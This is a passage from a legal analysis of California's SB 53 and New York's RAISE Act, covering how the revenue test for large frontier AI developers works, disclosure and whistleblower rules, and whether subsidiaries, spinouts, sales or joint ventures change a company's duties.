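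Only a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so unless a company states whether it is one, readers cannot tell whether its promises are enforceable under the act.

No company is publicly known to have declared that it is below the $500 million threshold. Companies don't have to declare this, and doing so would invite questions about their revenue.

### If a company gets it wrong

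A developer that lied about its revenue would probably not break SB 53's ban on false statements, which covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and its compliance with its framework. If a developer with $700 million in revenue announced that it had earned $400 million and published no framework, it would violate the act by not publishing the framework. The false announcement might break other laws, such as securities law if investors relied on it.

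A developer can violate the law by honestly misjudging its revenue. The ban on false statements has an exception for statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, but the duty to publish a framework has no such exception. If a developer carefully concludes that it had $490 million in revenue and a court later finds that it had $510 million, the developer should have published a framework. Its good faith would mainly affect the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

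Only California's Attorney General can bring that case, and would have to prove that the developer met both the computing test and the revenue test. No such suit is publicly known. A competitor or advocacy group that suspects a company of undercounting can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue under § 22757.15.

### What could an employee report?

An employee could report a developer that wrongly decides it is not large, because a large developer without a framework is violating SB 53. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated the act, even if the employee turns out to be mistaken. The employee can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

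The safety staff this section covers rarely know the relevant facts. They may know how much computing power a model took, but finance staff know the revenue and lawyers know who controls which company. A finance employee would have to rely on § 1102.5, the general whistleblower law. That law fits this case well because the employee would be reporting a legal violation and would not need to show that the model poses any danger.

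An employee may also have no way to raise the matter anonymously inside the company, because a developer that wrongly considers itself small has probably not set up the internal channel that large developers must provide.

In New York, § 740 of the Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The Attorney General's office has a whistleblower portal. In September, the office issued an alert inviting technology workers to use the portal to report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

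### New York's disclosure statement

New York requires a large developer to identify itself. Under § 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. A large developer that trains its models in Texas would need to file before selling access to New Yorkers.

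The statement must give the developer's name and every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and each office in New York, and three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering questions from DIGIT and other government bodies. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

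The developer must also list its owners. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a private laboratory, a cloud company owns 30%, a venture fund owns 12%, and several hundred employees own the rest in small amounts. The laboratory names the founder, the cloud company and the fund. If another investor held 8% and sold it three years ago, the laboratory names that investor too.

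If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. For xAI, whose parent SpaceX is publicly traded, that means SpaceX and possibly Elon Musk. Musk has most of SpaceX's votes, but the act does not specify whether a 50% "interest" means votes or a share of the company's value. The act is also unclear about any subsidiary of a publicly traded company. The subsidiary is privately held, so the 5% rule appears to apply, but so does the 50% rule because its parent is publicly traded. The sensible reading is that the ultimate parent's status determines which rule applies, because otherwise the 50% rule would hardly ever matter for a subsidiary.

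The list of owners helps a regulator look for affiliates but does not identify them. A founder with 12% of the shares and 58% of the votes might appear only as a 12% owner, and the founder's other companies would not appear. Section 1428 also does not list revenue among the required disclosures, but DIGIT can add it because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". A developer that then gave a false revenue figure would face the daily penalty for false information, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

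### Sharing the costs

DIGIT's parent department charges large developers for the cost of administering the act "in pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on a measure such as revenue or computing power, and the department does not appear to have published a formula.

The choice makes a large difference to the smaller filers. Suppose the yearly cost is $5 million and the five companies that are almost certainly large all register. With equal shares, each would pay $1 million. If the department split the cost in proportion to 2025 group revenue, Alphabet would pay about $3.1 million for Google, and Anthropic would pay about $36,000.

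Under either method, a company that wrongly stays off the register raises the other companies' bills. If five developers split the cost equally and a sixth joined, each company's bill would fall from $1 million to about $833,000. Filers therefore have a small financial reason to report a rival to DIGIT if it should have registered, and they may know more than the state does about that rival's customers and computing power.

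### Companies missing from New York's list

Section 1428 requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed. DIGIT only has to leave out the contact details, so it could apparently publish the owners too, though it isn't required to.

A company that considers itself below the threshold files nothing, so the list will contain only companies that file. An outsider could not tell from the list whether a missing developer has never trained a frontier model, has trained one but has too little revenue, has miscounted, or is deliberately not filing.

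The basic transparency report is little help in identifying middle-tier companies, even though a company that publishes one without a framework is in principle placing itself in that tier. Developers of much smaller models already put the same facts in ordinary model cards, so the report doesn't show that a company has trained a frontier model unless the company states that it is publishing the report to comply with the law.

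The department handles this differently in its cybersecurity rule for financial companies. Under 23 NYCRR 500.19(f), a company that qualifies for one of the rule's exemptions, including the one for small firms, must file a notice of exemption within 30 days of determining that it qualifies. The department therefore has a list of the companies that claim to be exempt and can question any claim that looks wrong. This is easier in finance than in AI because banks and insurers need licences and the department already knows who they are, while AI developers don't need a licence.

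DIGIT might still be able to require something similar. The New York State Senate's text of § 1429 allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency, and does not limit them to large developers. A rule could require every frontier developer to state its revenue range and name its affiliates. It would be hard to enforce against a developer that really was small, since the main penalty section covers only large ones. But that section does cover failure to file a required document, so it would apply to a company that ignored the rule and turned out to be large.

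New York's list will also help California. Because the two states use the same test, a company that registers in New York has effectively conceded that it is a large developer in California too. If the company has not published a framework, California's Attorney General would have a strong case against it without first investigating its revenue.

### How far New York has got

New York is still hiring the people who will run this system. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September. He is Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, who previously led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, according to Spangler. Staff from elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the act. Cristy Phillips will lead the Attorney General's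 ASSET unit, which was still recruiting in mid-November, EconoTimes reports. The unit will also enforce other AI safety laws and help investigators elsewhere in the office.

New York had not named any registered company by mid-November, and the act sets no date for publishing the list. The registration portal is behind a login, and Bot Mutiny found no covered company or product named in either the law or the Governor's announcement of the portal. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, a September 2026 report by Fingerlakes1.com, described the state as preparing to begin "directing" large developers to register. § 1428 has no procedure for designating a company, so "directing" should not be taken to mean that the state can decide who is large.

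A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Audits could catch errors in the revenue count, but only at companies required to have them. If the requirement applied only to registered developers, a company that wrongly failed to register would avoid the audit too.

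### What outsiders can find out

The revenue half of the test is usually easy to check for a listed company, because its audited annual report gives total revenue. The main drawback is that annual reports generally come out weeks after the new status takes effect on 1 January. The accounts also leave out companies that a controlling shareholder owns separately.

Private companies in the United States don't have to publish accounts. When they sell shares privately, they often file a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form has a field for the company's revenue range, but the highest option is "over $100,000,000" and the company may decline to answer. A truthful answer could therefore show that a developer was far below the $500 million threshold, but not that it was above it.

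That leaves leaks, estimates and the company's own announcements, which usually give run-rate revenue. To estimate revenue for the calendar year from a December run-rate, an outsider also needs to know how fast the company grew. If revenue grew by a steady proportion *g* each month, and *R* is the December run-rate, the year's revenue was

(R / 12) × (1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)^2 + … + 1/(1 + g)^11).

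The table gives the December run-rate at which the year's revenue reaches $500 million.

| Monthly growth during the year | December run-rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million |
| 5% | About $645 million |
| 10% | About $800 million |
| 20% | About $1.13 billion |

A company that announces a run-rate of $700 million in December would have earned more than $500 million that year if its revenue grew by 5% a month, but less if it grew by 10%. Outsiders would also have to add the revenue of affiliates and estimate the computing power used to train the company's models. They can confidently identify the largest developers, but they can usually only suspect that a private laboratory near the threshold qualifies.

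### What each state can demand

SB 53 gives no agency an express power to demand a company's revenue figures or inspect its accounts. California's Attorney General can use a general power under § 11181 of the Government Code to subpoena records in an investigation, and can obtain more through the court once a suit begins. The state's tax agency may have a sales figure from the company's return, but confidentiality law generally bars it from sharing returns with other officials for non-tax purposes.

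New York also lets DIGIT begin a case itself. DIGIT may impose the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing statement only "after notice and hearing", so it would have to notify the company and then show at the hearing that the company was large. The company could then ask a court to review the decision. The Attorney General can also sue, and § 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the office subpoena a business's records when it investigates repeated or persistent illegality.

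New York also makes it easier to connect the evidence, because DIGIT may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and the act requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. An incident report from a company that is not on the register could prompt someone to ask why, since by reporting an incident involving a frontier model, the company has already admitted that it meets the first half of the test.

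In either state, someone has to suspect a company before officials investigate its revenue, because neither act provides for routine checks that would help them decide where to use their subpoena powers. Those powers are strong enough to settle most questions about revenue.

### How a developer should make the decision

Neither act requires a developer to record how it decided whether it was large. A developer with revenue near $500 million should still keep a dated record, because that is the best evidence that a mistake was honest.

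A usable format already exists for the Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity rule. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), a commercial guide, has a worksheet for deciding whether a company belongs to the rule's class of larger companies. The worksheet lists each criterion with spaces for the company's figure, whether the figure meets the threshold, and notes. Under separate instructions in the workbook, companies that consider themselves exempt from a requirement should document why.

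For the AI acts, the record needs three parts, each signed by the person who knows the facts. The head of training records the computing power used for each model, including later fine-tuning, and the amount planned for any run about to start. The general counsel charts the developer's parent, subsidiary and sister companies, notes who holds voting rights and who can appoint directors, and explains each conclusion about control. The chief financial officer adds up worldwide revenue for the calendar year and records how the total accounts for resellers, credits and sales within the group. The chief executive or a board committee then approves the result.

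Where the law is unclear, the finance team should calculate the total under each plausible reading. Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model and has the following figures.

| Item | Amount | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the laboratory's own accounts | $455 million | Always |
| Fees kept by a cloud platform | $30 million | If the laboratory, not the platform, is the seller |
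| Revenue of another company in which the founder has a large stake | $25 million | If the founder controls both companies |

The total is $510 million if both the platform's fees and the founder's other company count, $485 million if only the fees count, and $480 million if only the other company counts. The laboratory is therefore large only if both count. If its lawyers are confident that one of them does not count, they can reasonably conclude that the laboratory is not large. If they are unsure about both, publishing a framework and registering is safer, because a good-faith mistake is not a defence.

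A developer that expects annual revenue near $500 million should make a forecast by early autumn, which leaves time to write a framework before 1 January. It should calculate the final figure as soon as it closes its December books. It should also recheck its total whenever it buys a company, gains a major investor or grants someone the right to appoint directors, since any of these could add an affiliate mid-year.

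If the final figure shows that the developer has been large since 1 January, it should publish its framework and file in New York immediately, because the daily penalty can keep growing until it does. The developer can explain the delay more easily if it kept the facts and calculations in a separate document from its lawyers' advice, because it can then show that document to either attorney general while keeping the advice confidential.

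## Could a company avoid the heavier duties with a subsidiary or a spinout?

A company with more than $500 million in revenue cannot avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, because both acts add the parent's revenue to the subsidiary's. It could probably avoid them by transferring the work to a company that neither it nor its owner controls. Whatever its revenue, a company that buys a finished frontier model may owe no duties at all, because it has not trained one.

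Suppose a software company has $10 billion in annual revenue from its main business. Its AI unit has trained one frontier model, which brings in another $100 million a year. The table shows the likely results of six structures that this company, or a similar one, might use.

| Structure | California | New York | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A wholly owned subsidiary trains the models | Subsidiary is large | Subsidiary is large | The parent plainly controls the subsidiary |
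| 2. The company sells its finished model to a new, independent company | Seller stays large but may have few duties for that model; buyer is probably outside the act | Same, and the seller must update its disclosure statement | Whether the buyer has trained anything |
| 3a. A spinout goes to dispersed shareholders | Not large | Not large | Whether the old parent keeps control in some other way |
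| 3b. A spinout has the same controlling founder as its old parent | Large | Large | The founder's votes in both companies |
| 4. Two large companies each own half of a joint venture | Probably large | Very probably large | Whether joint control counts as control |
| 5. An independent laboratory trains a model for a large company that pays for it | Laboratory is probably not large; payer is large if it "initiated the training" | Same, with a further argument against the payer | Who planned the training and whose chips it used |
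| 6. A newly formed spinout modifies a model inherited from its parent | Probably outside the act at first | Same, with a further argument against the spinout | Whether the parent's computing power counts |

### A subsidiary that trains the models

If the software company puts its AI unit into a subsidiary and the subsidiary trains the next model, the subsidiary is a large frontier developer because it and its affiliates have combined revenue of $10.1 billion.

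The company's best remaining argument is that only the subsidiary trained the model, so only the subsidiary owes the duties and faces the penalties. The parent can then leave the subsidiary with very little cash to pay them. An attorney general could answer that the parent is also a developer because it ordered the training. Even if the parent wins that point, the subsidiary still has to publish a framework and follow it.

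### Selling the finished model

A person who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, so the software company remains a large frontier developer after it sells the model. The buyer has neither trained the model nor started its training. If it runs the model unchanged, it appears to have no duties under either act, not even to report a serious safety incident.

The seller's remaining duties are less clear. Under § 22757.12 in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and its incident reports concern "its frontier models". If those phrases mean the models a developer owns, the seller has no duties left for the one it sold, but if they mean the models it developed, the duties continue. The definition of catastrophic risk supports the second reading, because it includes risk from a developer's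 "development" of a model as well as from its storage or use. But a seller cannot secure weights it no longer holds or decide how others use them, so a court would probably excuse it from most of the ongoing work the framework requires.

A seller that has never released the model before must still publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, before or at the time of the sale. Handing over the weights counts as deployment under both acts because it lets the buyer use, modify and copy the model. There is an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If the buyer planned to keep training the model, the seller could use that as an excuse to claim the exception.

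In New York, DIGIT would learn about the sale from the seller, because § 1428 in the New York State Senate's text requires the seller to renew its disclosure statement. The same section penalises "any person" that operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement, so DIGIT could try to fine the buyer. But the buyer probably has no statement to file, because it is not a large frontier developer.

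New York's original act addressed this problem in § 1420(9) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Under that clause, a company that received the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the large developer and took on all the associated duties. The clause applied only if the seller kept none of the rights, so a seller that kept a licence for its own products remained responsible. Either the buyer or the seller therefore had duties for the model. The clause was already in New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, the first Assembly version, and remained when Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The March 2026 amendment repealed it along with the rest of the original article, without adding a similar one. SB 53 has no such clause either.

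The ordinary law on buying a business does little to close the gap. A court can sometimes make a buyer pay the seller's old debts, for example when the buyer is the same business under a new name. That would help collect a penalty for something the seller did before the sale, but it would not make the buyer a company that "has trained" the model.

### A spinout with and without a controlling founder

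Now suppose the AI unit is already a subsidiary and trained the model itself. The software company gives all of the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders, so on the first day the same people own both companies. The spinout is still a frontier developer because it trained the model.

The acts define affiliates by common control, so having the same owners is not enough to make two companies affiliates. If the shareholders are numerous and do not coordinate, nobody controls either company. The spinout then counts only its own $100 million and is not large. The change might not take effect at once, because the acts do not specify which year's affiliates count.

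The result is different if a founder controls both companies. The founder described earlier holds super-voting shares that carry about 58% of the votes but make up only 12% of the stock. If the spinout copies this share structure, the founder controls it too, so the companies are affiliates and their combined revenue is still $10.1 billion. If every share in the spinout has one vote, the founder has 12% of the votes there and probably doesn't control it, so the spinout could avoid the heavier duties.

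A founder might promise to stay out of the spinout's affairs. Courts would probably use a practical test of control, which depends on whether someone has the power to direct a company, not whether they use it. Under that test, the promise is weak evidence that the founder lacks control. A binding transfer of the founder's votes to independent trustees would be much better evidence.

The best argument against a spinout with dispersed shareholders is that its former parent still runs it by contract. The parent might supply all of its chips, buy most of its output, choose most of its directors for the first five years and hold an option to buy the shares back. A supply contract alone does not amount to control, but choosing most of the directors normally does. A parent that wants to separate fully has to give up that right, and would be wise to give up the option too.

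### Who counts as a "person"?

In the remaining structures, companies work together without one owning the other, so the definition of "person" matters. The RAISE Act's definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert", but SB 53 does not define the word.

New York's definition first appeared in § 22602(m) of a California bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. New York's 2025 bill repeated the wording, and California then enacted SB 53 without it.

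California's general definitions do not supply the missing words. The California Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's main provisions, defines terms such as "county" and "oath" in its opening sections, *General Provisions* (2009), but not "person". Individual chapters have their own definitions. The one for unfair competition, in § 17201, *Person defined* (1977), includes "other organizations of persons" but applies only to that chapter. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Multifarious Meanings of "Person"* (2017) points out that the Corporations Code has several inconsistent definitions. The code's general definition includes a corporation as well as a natural person. A court would therefore give the word its ordinary legal meaning, which covers companies and individuals but does not clearly cover a loose group of them.

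Under § 16 of the California Business and Professions Code, the singular includes the plural unless the context requires otherwise, so California's phrase "a person controlling" a developer can mean two persons who control it together. This is still narrower than New York's wording, because each must be a person in the ordinary sense and the two must have control.

New York's wording treats a group as one person, so a group can control a developer or be one, but two companies don't become affiliates just because they cooperate. The Ohio General Assembly's *S. B. No. 146*, a bill on corporate liability, defines affiliates more broadly, to include anyone who "acts in concert with" a specified person. If New York had used that definition, a laboratory's closest business partner might be its affiliate without controlling it.

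The RAISE Act does not define "acting in concert". An ordinary contract cannot be enough, because almost every laboratory has one with a chip supplier or cloud company, and the act would then treat them all as one person. A court would more likely look for an agreement to pursue a shared aim relevant to the act, such as training a particular model or controlling the company that trains it.

### A joint venture with two equal owners

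Suppose the software company and a phone maker each own half of a joint venture that trains a frontier model. Each appoints half of the board, and both must approve every important decision. The venture has $100 million in revenue.

Two companies that share control of a joint venture equally can argue that neither of them controls it. The practical test is who has the power to direct the venture, and neither owner can make a decision without the other. Accounting practice gives this argument some support, because companies that share control equally normally do not include all of the venture's revenue in their consolidated accounts.

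The counterargument is that the two owners together decide everything the venture does, so it would be strange if no one controlled it. In New York, owners who run a venture under a joint agreement look like a group acting in concert. That group would be a person that controls the venture, and its members' revenue would put the venture far above $500 million. In California, the rule that the singular includes the plural supports the same result, but less certainly. A 50% test like the one in merger law would make each owner a controller individually.

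The owners might try to stay below the 50% figure. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the federal merger-notification rules, describes a new company in which two parties hold 49% each and an unrelated third party holds 2%. Under those rules nobody controls the company, because nobody holds half. The same split would help the owners much less under the AI acts if courts use the practical test, because two owners who have agreed how to vote together hold 98% of the votes. If they have no such agreement and the 2% holder settles their disputes, the case for joint control is weaker.

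### Paying another laboratory to train the model

A large company could try to avoid the heavier duties by not training any models itself. This helps only if it has never trained a frontier model, because a company that has trained one remains a frontier developer. Both acts also require a large developer to publish the full transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model", and neither specifies that the developer must have trained that model itself.

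Suppose the phone maker has never trained a frontier model. It pays an unaffiliated laboratory $300 million to train one and takes an exclusive licence to it. The laboratory has $50 million in other revenue. It is a frontier developer because it trained the model, but its total revenue of $350 million is below the $500 million threshold, so it is not a large one. The phone maker has more than enough revenue to be a large frontier developer, but it is a frontier developer only if it "initiated the training".

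On a narrow reading, a company initiates training when it starts its own training run that it has not yet finished. This fits the rest of the definition, which refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". An early version of New York's bill, from the State Senate in June 2025, had a separate rule with the same aim. It put duties on anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer once the run was complete. Lawmakers may therefore have wanted to cover unfinished runs without meaning to cover customers.

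On a broad reading, initiating training means causing it to begin, which a customer does by ordering and paying for a model. If lawmakers had wanted "initiated" only to cover unfinished runs, they could have written "begun to train". SB 1047 defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training", and SB 53 replaced this with a phrase that does not require the person to do the work. The broad reading also prevents a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by hiring a small laboratory for every run, since the laboratory would have only the lighter duties.

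Even on the broad reading, the phone maker must have used, or intended to use, the computing power itself, so the result would depend more on the facts of the deal than on dictionary definitions. If the phone maker chose the model's size and data, supplied its own chips and could stop the run, it probably initiated the training and used the computing power. If the laboratory had already planned the run and sold a licence to the finished model for a fixed price, the phone maker probably did neither. In cases between these two, New York could also argue that companies that plan and carry out a training run together are a group acting in concert, and that the group as a whole used the computing power.

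If the phone maker pays the laboratory to train a model, the fee counts as the laboratory's revenue. A $600 million fee paid in one year for work done that year would make the laboratory a large developer on its own revenue the following January. Spreading the work and the fee evenly over two years would keep the laboratory's total revenue at $350 million a year. Buying shares in the laboratory instead would add nothing to its revenue, but a large enough stake could give the phone maker control, and then all of the phone maker's revenue would count toward the $500 million test.

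A large company could also license an AI laboratory's technology and hire its staff without buying the laboratory. In December 2025 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip designer, and hired Groq's chief executive, president and main engineers. Groq continued as an independent company, and the two made no merger filing, according to HSF Kramer. In a similar deal with an AI laboratory, the laboratory would remain the developer of its existing model. The large company would have the licence and the staff but would not have trained a model until it started its own training run. However, a licence fee of that size would be revenue for the laboratory and would put it over the $500 million threshold.

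### Modifying an inherited model

In the sixth structure, the software company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It then forms a new company, gives it a copy of the weights and distributes the new company's shares to dispersed shareholders. The new company trains its copy with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

The modified model is a frontier model because the acts count the computing power used for both the original training run and later modifications, which totals 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) reads the test this way. But a person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. The spinout itself has used only a fifth of that amount.

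An attorney general would argue that the parent's operations count for the spinout, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and those specifications expressly include the original run. The argument is stronger when neither company reached the threshold alone. If the parent had used 8 × 10^25 operations and the spinout 3 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but it would have no frontier developer unless the two amounts were added together.

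The spinout would answer that counting other people's computing power leads to worse results, because a student who spent $500 adjusting an openly released frontier model would become a frontier developer. The words "the person has used" prevent this, and they contain no exception for spinouts. The spinout's reading is probably the better one, so the spinout would stay outside both acts until it had used, or planned to use, enough computing power itself. In New York, an attorney general could still try to show that the parent and the spinout planned the whole project together and acted in concert.

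SB 1047 had a clearer rule. If someone fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the resulting model was also covered and whoever did the fine-tuning counted as a developer. The spinout in the example would not have met this test, but it would have if it had used 4 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. SB 53 dropped this rule, so the answer now depends on the general definition.

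A spinout's status therefore depends on which legal entity the software company uses. If it spins out the subsidiary that trained the model, the spinout is a frontier developer from the start. If it instead copies the weights into a new company, that company probably isn't a frontier developer, even with the same staff, model and shareholders.

### The clause on corporate structure that lawmakers dropped

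Neither act has an anti-avoidance rule, which would disregard a transaction or structure made to escape a duty. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Newsom vetoed a month later, came close to having one. Section 22606(c)(2) of the bill's final text would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" designed their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure hindered the recovery of penalties or damages or the granting of an injunction.

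New York's 2025 bill included the clause almost word for word in both the first Assembly version and the Senate version of 3 June. The version of 9 June omitted it, and both houses passed that version three days later, according to the dates in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). The act that Hochul signed in December did not contain it either.

The clause would have had less effect than its wording suggests, because it applied only to affiliates and only determined which companies had to pay once a developer was liable. In the first structure and in the spinout with a controlling founder, the affiliate's revenue already counts. A spinout with dispersed shareholders has no affiliate to which the clause could apply. New York's 2026 repeal of its transfer clause mattered more for the six structures, because that clause covered sales to unrelated buyers.

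### How privacy law and merger law treat avoidance

California's Consumer Privacy Act, whose revenue test SB 53 closely resembles, does have an anti-avoidance rule. California Civil Code § 1798.190, *Anti-Avoidance* (2023), requires a court or the privacy agency to ignore intermediate steps if they were parts of a single transaction that the parties intended from the beginning to avoid the law.

If the AI acts had a rule like that, it would cover only some of the six structures. When a new company receives a copy of the weights just before a spinout, a court could ignore the copying and treat the new company as the business that trained the model. The rule would be much harder to apply to a permanent sale to an independent buyer, because the buyer still ends up with the model even if the court ignores the intermediate steps.

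The federal merger-notification rules, which require companies to report large mergers before completing them, go further. Rule 801.90, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), disregards any transaction or "device" used for the purpose of avoiding the duty to report, and applies the law to the substance of the deal. The FTC has explained that a device that only delays the filing also breaks the rule.

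The best-known case resembles a spinout that another company holds options to buy. In March 2016 Toshiba needed to sell its medical equipment business to Canon before its financial year ended, which left no time for a merger review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options over almost all the voting shares. A specially created company held the remaining voting shares for a nominal payment. Canon used its options in December, after the review. The government alleged that Canon had been the real owner since March, because the special company could neither gain nor lose from the business. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

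In another case, the construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers in 1987, just under the $15 million reporting threshold at the time. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions, with no partner holding half, and the partnership bought more Koppers shares without reporting. Beazer had arranged in advance to take over its partners' shares, and did so after its own merger filing. It later paid a $760,000 penalty.

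By analogy, a rule like this would catch an AI company that placed its laboratory with a friendly owner and kept an option to take it back. Its effect on a genuine spinout is less clear. The FTC's staff treat a structure as a device for avoidance if the benefit that motivated it came from avoiding or delaying the filing, even if the parties also had a legitimate business reason. HSF Kramer argues for a narrower rule, under which a deal with real economic effects is lawful unless there is some further sign of subterfuge. The firm says companies may deliberately price a deal just below the threshold, because they have not bought more than the threshold allows.

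The same disagreement would arise if a company gave its AI business to dispersed shareholders to escape the frontier duties. The plan might fail under the FTC staff's question but would probably be allowed under the law firm's approach, since the company really would have given up the business. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal raised a similar issue in March 2026, when they asked Nvidia whether it had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. HSF Kramer thinks Rule 801.90 fits that deal poorly, because nothing in it was due to change hands again later.

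These rules also help a company that wants to restructure. California's lawmakers had models for an anti-avoidance clause in the privacy law and SB 1047, but they included neither in SB 53. A company could argue that they left such a clause out deliberately and that a court should not add one.

### Can a court look through the companies?

Courts have their own ways to disregard corporate structures. The law normally treats each company as separate from its owners, but courts respect that separation only while it reflects reality, according to the law firm Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law*. A California court can "pierce the veil" and hold an owner responsible for a company's obligations if the two are so closely mixed that they have no real separate existence and if respecting the separation would produce an unjust result. The single-enterprise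 doctrine applies the same idea to sister companies that run as one business. New York's courts generally require that the owner completely dominated the company in the matter at issue and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the plaintiff.

These doctrines mainly determine who pays. In *Severs v. Garcia* (2025), the federal court for the Northern District of California described the state procedure for adding another debtor to an existing judgment. Suppose California's Attorney General wins a $1 million penalty against the software company's subsidiary, and the parent has been moving all of the subsidiary's cash into its own account every night. The Attorney General could ask the court to add the parent to the judgment. The company in the first structure therefore can't count on avoiding a penalty by leaving the subsidiary without money.

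Veil-piercing is much less useful for deciding whether a developer is large. If two companies have the same controller, the affiliate rule already combines their revenue without any proof of misconduct. If a spinout has independent shareholders, its own directors and its own bank account, a court would find no mixing of the two businesses. A company's wish to avoid a regulation is also not enough by itself to justify piercing the veil, because the law allows people to form separate companies to limit their legal exposure, and they commonly do.

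### Stretching the existing words

Section 5(b) of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires the act to be construed liberally, which could help courts interpret its unclear phrases. If "control" or "initiated the training" has two reasonable meanings, a court has a reason to choose the one that keeps a powerful model under the heavier duties. The history of the revenue test also supports that reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the test to spare startups, and most people would not call a newly renamed unit of a $10 billion company a startup.

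But liberal construction cannot remove words from the statute. The act applies to a person who "has trained" or initiated the training of a model, and a buyer of a finished model has done neither. The legislature also found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". A truly independent spinout with $100 million in revenue could cite that finding as evidence that lawmakers knew about the gap and chose to leave it for later legislation. Courts also tend to read penalty provisions narrowly when the wording is unclear, because a company should be able to tell in advance what it can be fined for.

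The RAISE Act gives DIGIT the power to make rules, though it has no instruction to construe the act liberally. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists this direct authority, which includes considering additional reporting requirements, among the differences between the two acts. DIGIT could define "acting in concert", explain when a customer initiates training, and list the contract terms it regards as signs of control over a spinout. A court would probably take such rules seriously if they reasonably interpreted words already in the act.

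DIGIT probably could not bring back the transfer clause by rule. Treating every buyer of a frontier model as a developer would extend the duties to companies that the legislature left out, and the original article, which the legislature repealed, contained such a clause. DIGIT could more safely require a large developer to report who is buying its model and what rights the developer is keeping, which would at least show where the model had gone.

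No California agency could do the same, because the September 2025 amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If a company found a structure that avoided the heavier duties, California would need a favourable court ruling or a new statute to stop others from copying it.

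## Would a company find it worth restructuring?

For most companies, restructuring would cost far more than complying with the duties it would avoid. The most likely exceptions are AI labs that could stay below $500 million in revenue with a small change, such as rewriting a reseller contract or selling a minority stake instead of a controlling one.

### What a company would save

City Journal's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) gives one of the few published estimates of how much work compliance would take. It asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

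These figures are weak evidence. They are the models' guesses, and the highest is more than twice the lowest even for the first year. They are also for the June 2025 version of the bill, which required outside audits. The final act dropped that requirement but added the disclosure statement and the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

The hours still give a rough idea of the cost of the paperwork. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* quotes the hourly wages that California officials used to estimate the cost of privacy assessments, which were $100.61 for lawyers and $56.40 on average across clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers. AI safety specialists can cost much more, so the last column of the table uses $500 an hour.

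| Estimate | Hours | At $56.40 | At $100.61 | At $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lowest | 1,070 | $60,000 | $108,000 | $535,000 |
| First year, highest | 2,810 | $158,000 | $283,000 | $1.4 million |
| Later years, lowest | 280 | $16,000 | $28,000 | $140,000 |
| Later years, highest | 1,600 | $90,000 | $161,000 | $800,000 |

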